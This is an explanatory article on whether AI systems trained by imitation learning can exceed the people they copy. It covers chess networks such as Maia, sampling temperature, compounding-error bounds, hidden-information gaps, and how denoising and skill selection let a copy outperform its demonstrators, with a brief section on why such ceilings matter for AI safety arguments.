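# Performance ceilings of AI systems trained to imitate people

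## What does it mean for an imitator to have a ceiling?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to act as another agent, the demonstrator, acts. The demonstrator is usually a person or a large group of people, but it can be another program. The system learns from a record of what the demonstrator did in each situation, and it gets no score for how well things turned out. People have therefore long suspected that a system that learns only from human behaviour, and only to reproduce it, may end up no more capable than the humans in the record. Whether that ceiling is real depends a good deal on which humans the system is compared with and how long they had to think.

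Chess is a convenient example. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, the servers record each move and how long the player took, and strong programs can grade every move.

### Copying moves and learning to win

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a neural network trained on human games from Lichess, a free chess server. Most chess programs look for the move most likely to win, but Maia predicts the move a human will play. During training, the network receives a position and assigns a probability to each possible move. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give slightly more probability to the move the human played. If players at some level tend to lose their queen in a certain kind of position, a good copy of them will tend to lose its queen there too.

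This is behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning and, according to a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, the foundational one in the deep-learning era. The data are pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. The model is a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

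$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Winning appears nowhere in the formula. (There are other kinds of imitation learning. Some methods first infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then pursue that, which can take them past the demonstrator.)

Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, does not require human games. The network plays and receives a reward when it wins, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Maia adapts the same kind of network to human games, without the search through future positions that AlphaZero performs before each move.

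A newer design shows even more clearly that the architecture does not set the ceiling. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one architecture for two purposes. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves in a standard test set of human games. Trained on games that an engine had played against itself, and built into the engine Leela Chess Zero, it added over 100 points to Leela's rating and helped Leela win tournaments against Stockfish, the usual champion among programs. The second network is also an imitator, strictly speaking, but the engine it copies was already far stronger than any human.

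Language models follow the same pattern with text in place of moves. A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in a huge body of writing, which amounts to behavior cloning of everyone who wrote it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess networks in a similar way, to predict the next character in games written out as text, with no board and no statement of the rules. Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation on a smaller set of chosen examples from a more select group of demonstrators. These might be a few thousand grandmaster games for the chess model, or good answers to questions for a language model. Most language models in use have also gone through reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all the leading ones as reinforcement learners that are penalized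 for departing from a base model that only predicts. Their abilities are therefore poor evidence of what imitation achieves alone, unless the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning can be separated.

The network outputs probabilities, which still have to be turned into a move. Suppose it gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Drawing at random in those proportions reproduces the demonstrators' habits, including their errors. Lowering the sampling temperature $\tau$ shifts probability towards the likelier moves. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.5$ the three moves get about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the most likely move gets more than 99%, so low-temperature sampling nearly always plays it. The same trained network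 can play at quite different strengths depending on $\tau$, so a claim about an imitator's level has to include how it samples.

### Which humans?

"Human level" in chess could mean anything within a wide range of ratings. Monroe and colleagues estimate that ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the mean rating on Lichess was 1525, and a tenth of players were above 2000.

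The lowest bar worth discussing is the average demonstrator, the mean score of the people in the training data. Next comes the best demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues use this one, and give it an exact form: if $R(f)$ is the average reward that a player $f$ earns, the model $\hat f$ exceeds its sources when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

where the $f_i$ are the individual demonstrators. This sounds demanding, and it can be, but everything hangs on who is in the data. One of their networks saw only games by players rated up to 1000 and, at low temperature, played at around 1500. It had passed every one of its teachers and arrived at about the Lichess average. The best person alive was still more than a thousand points away.

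That person sets a third line, which for many practical purposes is the one people mean by "superhuman". An organised group may set a fourth, higher line. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in the spring of 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew a single game against more than 143,000 people, who voted on each move. Anyone could join. According to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, the crowd had five coaches, over 30,000 forum comments and six weeks. The crowd also came within 700 votes of throwing away a piece on move five. A year earlier, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of around 70,000. Two games are thin evidence, but they suggest that a crowd of mostly ordinary players, with some organisation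 and expert advice, can play far above the level of its typical member, though not necessarily above the champion's.

The fifth line is the performance of one person given far more time. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared how 20 grandmasters, among the strongest players in the world, played in two tournaments, one allowing about three minutes a move and the other about 7.5 seconds. They used a chess engine to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available, in units of a pawn. The average loss per move was 0.20 in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games. An AI that perfectly imitated a grandmaster's fast games would therefore play clearly worse than the same grandmaster with more time.

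In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how many people a system can outperform and how long those people get to work. A "t-AGI" does better than most human experts at most thinking tasks when each expert gets time $t$ per task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. A "(t, n)-AGI" beats any group of $n$ people working together for time $t$. Ngo usually reserves "superintelligence" for a system that beats eight billion people working together for one year. An imitator could outperform one person given one minute and still be far from superintelligence.

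### Above one line, below another

An imitator's ability is clearer when compared with a particular person, given a particular thinking time, than with "human level". Suppose Anna knows rook endings thoroughly and Ben has memorised a great many chess openings. With a minute for each move, a faithful copy of Anna will outplay Ben in rook endings and do worse than him in the opening. With an hour for each move, the copy may work out at the board much of what Ben remembers, and with long enough it might pass him everywhere. The question of when the copy reached "human level" has no answer until we specify the human and how long each side gets to think. Whether more time closes every such gap is a separate and much harder question.

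Something similar happens in real imitators. Maia's successors never had the clock as an input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks on the same games, one with information about the clock and one without. Human players in their data gave away an average of 60 hundredths of a pawn per move when they had over half their time left, and 136 when they had under a twentieth. The network without the clock could not match this decline. It was weaker than the humans when they had ample time, and about 15 hundredths of a pawn per move stronger than them in the worst time trouble. In positions where players were that short of time, the humans blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network without the clock on 9.5%, and the network with it on 11.4%.

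So the same network played worse than the people it copied when they had time to think, and better when they were short of time. It had learned an average of their hurried and unhurried play, which is better than their hurried play alone. It had not learned anything about chess that they did not know, so describing the time-trouble result as "the imitator outperformed humans" would be true but rather misleading.

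Comparisons between AI systems have the same problem, because a lead at one time limit is weak evidence of a lead at the next. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the maximum. But each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points for the GPT models, while for the Claude models the gain grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

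### Quality is only one of the things that matter

All five lines concern the quality of a decision, which is separate from speed, breadth and cost. An imitator can far outperform any person on those three while its individual moves are no better than a club player's.

AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can handle, measured by the time a human expert needs. The rating therefore reflects the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. An agent rated at two hours also cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in that time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, always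 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and it finds quite different time horizons in other fields.

Breadth is the easiest advantage for an imitator to gain, since its training data can come from more people than anyone could meet. Maia-3 is a single network that can play chess like a beginner or a master, depending on the rating it is given. Imitators are often cheaper to run, too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that, once trained, the copy can run as a compact network with fixed memory and a fixed time per decision, even if the original demonstrator was a slow and expensive program. Dziwniel and Lu trained each of their chess networks on a single graphics card. A thousand copies of a 1500-rated player could run day and night for very little money and be useful for many things, but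 each would still play at a 1500 level.

### Why the ceiling matters for safety

Safety researchers took an interest in imitation because reinforcement learning worries them. A reinforcement learner is trained to maximise its reward, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues warn that the results can be very bad even if the reward only rarely departs from what the designers want. With imitation, designers don't have to write the goal down. Records of human behaviour show restraint as well as skill, so a good imitator may reproduce judgement that nobody would have thought to specify. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives avoiding the problems of maximisation as a reason for trying to "fix" direct imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction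 and answering six arguments that they would.

Safety of this kind does little good if nobody uses the system. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger remarks that doing nothing is also quite safe but just as unacceptable, because it leaves the world where it would have been anyway.

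A ceiling at human level directly affects performance competitiveness, and several researchers have thought it decisive. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, expected imitation to lose out to other methods in the long run, though it might first supply assistants for alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accept that imitation has much the same safety benefits as their own proposal, but see no reason to expect a pure imitator to generalise beyond the capability of the people it copies.

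Some proposals try to remove the ceiling while still imitating people. Amplification builds a stronger system from a weaker one by letting a person, or a model of one, consult many copies of the weaker system. Distillation trains a single model to directly give the answers that a slower or larger system produces. Christiano's name for the ideal end point of repeating these two steps, with imitation as the training method, is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an enormous tree of people who answer questions by asking one another subquestions.

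Some people, though, see the ceiling as an advantage, because if an imitator could never pass human level, one might train it without fear of creating a superhuman agent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that developers train these systems to imitate almost everything people have written, rather than one person, and then add tools, fast search and the possibility of many copies. If they are right, imitation is more useful than its critics feared, and a safety case that relied on the ceiling has lost its main support.

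## Why should a faithful copy do no better than the people it copies?

Zhang and colleagues gave a short proof that a perfect copy of several experts cannot score higher on average than the best of them, as long as nobody adjusts how the copy samples its answers.

### The copy is an average

Suppose $k$ experts answer the questions in the training data. Each question $x$ goes to one of them at random, and expert $i$ gives the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. The recorded answers to $x$ then follow the average of the experts' distributions:

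$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Training looks for the model $f$ with the lowest cross-entropy, which is the behavior cloning loss with endless data. On each question, it splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar f, f) = H(\bar f) + D_{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)$$

The model doesn't affect $H(\bar f)$. The other part, $D_{KL}$, is zero if the model's probabilities exactly match the experts' average and positive otherwise. So the best possible model $\hat f$ is $\bar f$.

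Expected reward is linear in these probabilities. If the answer $y$ is worth $r(x,y)$ points, then a player $f$ expects $\sum_y f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ on that question, and averaging the probabilities averages the points. Therefore

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three experts get 50%, 60% and 70% of exam questions right and contribute equally to the training data, 60% of the answers in that data are right. A copy that draws its answers in the same proportions will therefore average 60%, ten points below the best expert. It may do better on a particular exam by luck, but its average could match the best expert's only if all three were equally good.

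Inferring which expert it is imitating does not raise the copy's average score. Suppose each exam paper comes from a single expert, and the copy can use the earlier answers and distinguish right ones from wrong ones. After one right answer, the 70% expert is most likely to be the author, and the copy's chance of answering the next question correctly rises to about 61%. After one wrong answer, it falls to about 58%. The first answer is right 60% of the time, so the copy's average on the next question is still 60%.

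### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, that data are unlimited, that the model can represent any function, and that nobody changes the model's output probabilities before sampling. It also assumes that the test questions come from a fixed distribution, so one answer never affects the next question.

The ceiling doesn't depend on each expert being equally likely to have written the data. If the 50% expert had written most of it, the copy would score closer to 50%, and a weighted average still can't exceed the highest score in it. But the copy can outscore every expert if the experts choose their questions. Suppose one person gets 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of history questions right, another person is the reverse, and each writes only about their own subject. On a test that is half chemistry and half history,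 each of them scores 70% and a faithful copy of both scores 90%. People do tend to write about what they know, so the assumption that experts don't choose their questions probably fails for most real text. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model might outperform its experts when it fails, and leave the analysis to future work. The copy in this example still has a ceiling, but a higher one, because on any given question it does no better than the best person for that question.

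Developers often deliberately break the sampling assumption. The chess network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a level of around 1500 through low-temperature sampling.

Training data are always limited, which usually makes the copy worse. Zhang and colleagues had about a billion chess games, yet between roughly move 16 and the endgame most positions occurred only once. The network has to guess what its experts would have done from similar-looking positions, and some guesses will be wrong. Wrong guesses are especially harmful when the test distribution also isn't fixed, as in any task where an action affects what happens next.

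### Small mistakes in unfamiliar places

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human driver. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Adding more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all much alike, so the program learned little about recovering from its own mistakes. The same problem arose in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because its training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

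This is compounding error. A small mistake takes the copy somewhere its demonstrator never went, where it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let an episode last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the copy's average error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. If $J$ is the total expected cost, then

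$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert. One factor of $T$ is there because the copy has $T$ chances to slip, and the other because a slip can spoil up to $T$ steps.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra loss is at most $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. But 100 is the most anyone could lose in 100 steps, so the bound is already uninformative.

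The bound's worst case can happen. A copy that always gets the first step wrong and would get the other 99 right has an average error rate of 1%, but if the first mistake leaves it unable to recover, it loses all 100 steps. Evenly spread errors do less damage. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins every later step, the copy loses about 37 steps on average. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a sequence-prediction task in which later mistakes can cancel earlier ones. It gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps at a 1% error rate, compared with the one expected from the training error.

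Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a copy on the expert's own episodes. The copy then acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it got into. DAgger adds those answers to the data, trains again on everything, and repeats. On the kart track, with one lap per round, the copy stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

DAgger also improves the guarantee. Apart from a small constant, the copy's extra loss is now at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake loses at most two steps before the expert is back on course, the bound for a 1% error rate over 100 steps drops from 100 to 2. However, $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the copy gets itself into, where it may be harder to keep low. And if even the expert can't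 recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who is available to answer questions, which rules out most of the people whose writing trains a language model.

### When length does no harm

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that under certain conditions the length of a task doesn't affect how well a system can copy from a fixed record. The standard view for years had been that such copying must get worse on long tasks.

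Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra instead start from the number of complete demonstrations, $n$. With the logarithmic loss that behavior cloning normally uses, the losses at each step add up to the log-probability of the whole episode, so training fits whole episodes as well as single actions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for text. Suppose training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of possible models, one of which is identical to the demonstrator, and a finished text gets a quality score between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the copy's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

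$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Length appears nowhere in this. Four times as many demonstrations halve the possible shortfall, whether the texts have 100 words or 10,000.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. A copy that errs on 1% of steps can fail badly over 100 steps, but enough demonstrations will push its error rate far below 1%, and longer demonstrations contain more actions to learn from. The new bound also covers only how the copy catches up with the demonstrator, and gives no reason to expect the copy to do better.

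The conditions are strict, though. The reward for a whole episode must not grow with its length, as when a proof gets one mark for being correct. The set of models must contain the demonstrator and must not become richer as episodes get longer. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examined what happens when conditions like these fail, and two of them share authors with the original result.

Rohatgi and colleagues dropped the assumption that some available model matches the demonstrator, which may fail if, for instance, a network is too small to represent everyone who writes on the internet. They found that length then matters again. In some problems, the best available model is within a squared distance $\epsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, but next-token prediction picks one whose squared distance is about $\epsilon^2$ times the length. Ignoring constants, the possible loss in quality on texts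 of 1,000 words could go from 1 point in 100 to about 32 points in 100. Another statistical method avoids this in principle but is impractical to compute, and they proved that no method that adds up losses step by step can avoid the dependence on length.

Robots fare worse because their actions are continuous. A robot arm will always be off by some fraction of a degree, whereas a chess program can play exactly the expert's move. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a simple, smooth imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that naturally settle after a disturbance. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than the learned policies. Planning several actions at a time helped, and they also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations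 limit the problem. Another option is to divide the continuous actions into discrete bins. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a quadratic bound on the error in that case, provided that the system is stable and the binned policy is smooth enough.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered a demonstrator who makes random slips and asked what it takes to match the same demonstrator without the slips, which would modestly exceed the teacher in the data. With a fixed record, this can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with their length. If each step has a 10% chance of a slip, for example, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 will be clean. Having the same unreliable teacher say what to do in the situations the copy itself reaches, as DAgger does, reduces this to polynomial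 growth. In tests on modular addition and on GSM-8K, a set of mathematics problems, their version of this method did far better than plain copying when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it wasn't. This may be why language model developers often do better with interactive copying, even though theory gives it no general advantage when the teacher makes no slips.

### Language models and their own mistakes

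Language models show something like compounding error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

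Accuracy on individual turns also got worse, which a constant error rate would not explain. Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. At turn 100, models were much more accurate after a clean record than after one full of mistakes, and making the models larger did not remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, and the exam example suggests why. After a wrong answer, a faithful copy should become slightly worse, because a weaker expert is now more likely to be the one answering. This doesn't lower its average as long as the wrong answers are ones the experts would have given. But if the copy also makes mistakes of its own, it will continue as a weaker expert would, and its average will fall below 60. Models that reason at length before answering did not have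 this problem, but many of them have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Copying someone who knows more

A copy can also fall short because its demonstrator acted on information that it doesn't have. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give an example with four doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen afresh each time, hides a reward of 2, and the other two cost the player 2. The expert knows where the prize is and always earns 2. The copy sees the expert open each of the three unlocked doors equally often, with nothing to indicate why, so it learns to pick one of them at random. It earns

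$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}$$

on average. A player who didn't know where the prize was could have learned the combination by trial and error and earned 1 every time, but the expert never touches the lock, so the copy never learns to either.

Weihs and colleagues prove that, in general, the copy learns the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the copy can't see. In the exam example, averaging did little harm because the expert and the copy saw the same question, and the copy still got the average score. Here the expert's choice is good only because it matches the hidden fact. Averaging destroys that match and leaves the copy choosing at random, and more demonstrations would only bring the frequencies of its choices closer to the expert's average.

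Hidden information is common outside toy problems. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose sensors differ from a human driver's eyes. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same difficulty as the door example. A less informed agent needs to explore, but an informed expert never demonstrates exploring. Weihs and colleagues addressed this by imitating the expert only where the copy could reproduce the expert's choice from what it sees, and using reinforcement learning elsewhere.

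Sometimes a copy can find out what it is missing. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a copy that practises in the situations its own actions lead to can nearly match the expert over time, if its history gradually reveals the hidden fact and its early mistakes are recoverable. That wouldn't help in the doors example, because the prize moves every time.

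## How can a model trained on many people beat every one of them?

A model that imitates several people scores only their average if it samples faithfully from their answers and the people were assigned questions at random. If either condition changes, the model can beat all of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways this can happen into three types, each of which needs different data.

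"A Taxonomy of Transcendence" describes three ways a model can outperform all the people it learned from. The first is "skill denoising". If many people answer the same questions and make different mistakes, the right answer will be more common than any one wrong answer, and the model can learn it. The second is "skill selection", which happens when the people who write most about a subject are the ones who know it well. If lawyers write most of the text about law, for example, a model trained on that text will mostly imitate lawyers on legal questions. The third is "skill generalization", in which the model combines facts that different people know. This requires enough training examples that combine facts in the same way.

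In all three cases, the model has to score higher on average than its best single demonstrator. Every demonstrator takes the whole test, including the parts they would never have chosen to write about, so the standard is easier to meet when the demonstrators are specialists.

### Errors that cancel

Denoising can work with a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who knows every answer but sometimes picks one at random instead. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert picks at random 90% of the time. The expert is right 19% of the time (10% from knowledge and 9% from luck), and each wrong answer comes up 9% of the time. The right answer is still the most common one, so a model that learns these frequencies and always gives the most common answer gets everything right.

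This also works for a group of experts who each know one area perfectly and guess everywhere else. With ten experts and four possible answers, one expert knows the answer to each question and nine guess. Together, the experts choose the right answer 32.5% of the time and each wrong answer 22.5% of the time. If the test covers the ten areas equally, each expert averages 32.5%, while the copy can again get 100%.

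Zhang and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the copy outperforms its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would outperform that expert.

Low-temperature sampling has been described as a majority vote, which is roughly right. But suppose one chess player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder A, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder B. If each voted for their most likely move, both would vote for a blunder. Averaging their probabilities gives 40% for the right move and 30% for each blunder, so a model trained on both players plays the right move at low temperature.

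Abreu and colleagues tested denoising with simulated experts. They took the structure of a real database of facts and had a language model invent new names for everything in it, so that no model could already know the answers. The new database had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and 54,500 facts linking them. Each expert had correct beliefs about a random share of the facts and a fixed false belief about each of the others, with another entity of the same type in place of the right one. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs that the simulated experts wrote about the entities.

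With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the averaging proof predicts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the right answer and the other 80 disagree with each other. The number of experts matters because each one repeats the same false beliefs every time, so a model trained on one expert would learn those beliefs as firmly as the true ones.

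### Three chess networks

The best-known test with real people is the chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The first network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks received no player ratings or grades for individual moves.

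To measure strength, Zhang and colleagues first had Stockfish, at three weakened settings, play several hundred games against Maia programs, which gave it ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each network then played 100 games against each setting. A network that couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95%, so the network capped at 1000 would have beaten even the best players in its data quite easily. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, and the other two exceeded theirs only at low temperatures.

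To find out where the extra strength came from, Zhang and colleagues looked at 100 games that the 1000-capped network played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of winning | 37.8% | 39.95% |
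| Move was Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Move was among Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain was about two percentage points per move, which adds up over a game averaging 38 moves. In most positions the temperature made little difference, but in a few it improved the chance of winning by more than five points. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonable moves for a while and then blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids most of the blunders. The table also shows that the network was still the weaker side. Zhang and colleagues put its rating nearer 1450 than 1500 when discussing these games.

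They explain the third network's failure by a lack of diversity in its training data. A player rated 1000 may be something like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the mistakes that keep a 1500 player from playing like a 2000 player are less random and come more from things that no 1500 player understands. As a check, they took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games and measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The spread was widest in the data capped at 1000 and narrowest in the data capped at 1500.

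This is plausible but fairly weak evidence. It compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. All three networks also ended up near 1500, as we would expect if a network of this size that isn't given the board position couldn't play much better, whichever human games it was trained on. But Zhang and colleagues report that one of the Maia networks, which is given the position, also plays at about 1500 after training on players rated 1100 to 1200. So limited network size probably isn't the whole explanation, at least for the weaker players.

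Zhang and colleagues also tried lower temperatures on language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, and the models answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately. This shows that lower temperatures remove some errors, but not that the models beat their demonstrators, because nobody knows how well the people who wrote the models' training data would have done on the same questions.

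### Errors that people share

Removing errors this way works only if people make different ones. Suppose each question on a test has one right answer and four wrong ones. On half the questions, 40% of people are right and the rest spread evenly over the wrong answers, with 15% choosing each. On the other half, 30% are right, 50% believe the same wrong answer, and the remaining 20% spread evenly over the other three. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly would score as follows:

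| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Half of people share one error | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Whole test | 35% | 45% | 50% |

The overall score goes up, but the model now gives each shared misconception every time, whereas a faithful copy would have given it half the time. The overall score alone doesn't show this.

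Whether 50% beats the best demonstrator depends on who is right on each question, which the percentages don't show. If different people are right on different questions, everyone may score about 35%, and the model beats them all. But if the same 30% of people are right on every question, they score 100%, far better than the model.

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote between two options, one of them correct, can be more reliable than any single voter. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With voters who are each right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes an extension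 by List and Goodin to more than two options, where the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. In the example above, this condition holds for the first half of the test but not the second.

Independence is the assumption that most often fails. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same mistaken theory at school. If one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem that instead assumes votes are independent given the circumstances voters share. They allow some circumstances to mislead most voters, as long as helpful ones are at least as common as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more likely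 to be right than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100%. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

Their theorem covers two options, but the same happens in the five-answer example. The circumstances favour the truth on half of the questions, so the most common answer is right on half of them, and adding a million similar people would not change that. Real crowds are often even less independent. For example, the crowd that drew with Magnus Carlsen had coaches, who gave its votes a common cause.

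Unlike a jury, training data also don't give each person one vote. A model learns from each piece of text, so someone who writes a hundred times as much counts a hundred times as much. This does less harm if the people who write the most about a subject are the ones who know it best.

### People who write about what they know

Skill selection is the case where they are. Let $g(i \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ wrote the text about question $x$. A faithful copy's answers then follow a weighted average of the experts' answers, with weights that can change from one question to the next:

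$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove (as their Theorem 2.1) that the copy can exceed both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of test questions, and $r_x(f_a)$ is $a$'s expected score on question $x$. In words, each expert has to write more, on the whole, about the questions they are better at.

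In the earlier example, one person gets 90% in chemistry and 50% in history, and the other does the reverse. If each writes only about their own subject, the product is $0.4 \times 1$ on the chemistry questions and $(-0.4) \times (-1)$ on the history questions, so the average is 0.4. If both write equally about everything, the average is zero and the copy scores 70%, the same as each of them. If each writes three quarters of the text on their own subject, the copy scores 80%. In this symmetrical case, any preference for their own subject is enough for the copy to beat them both, even at temperature 1.

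The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose $a$ is 20 percentage points better than $b$ at everything and writes 80% of the text on every question. The expectation is positive, at $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, but the copy scores four points below $a$ because a fifth of its answers come from $b$. This can happen because the proof adds two requirements, that the copy beats $a$ and that it beats $b$, and their sum can be positive when only one of them holds.

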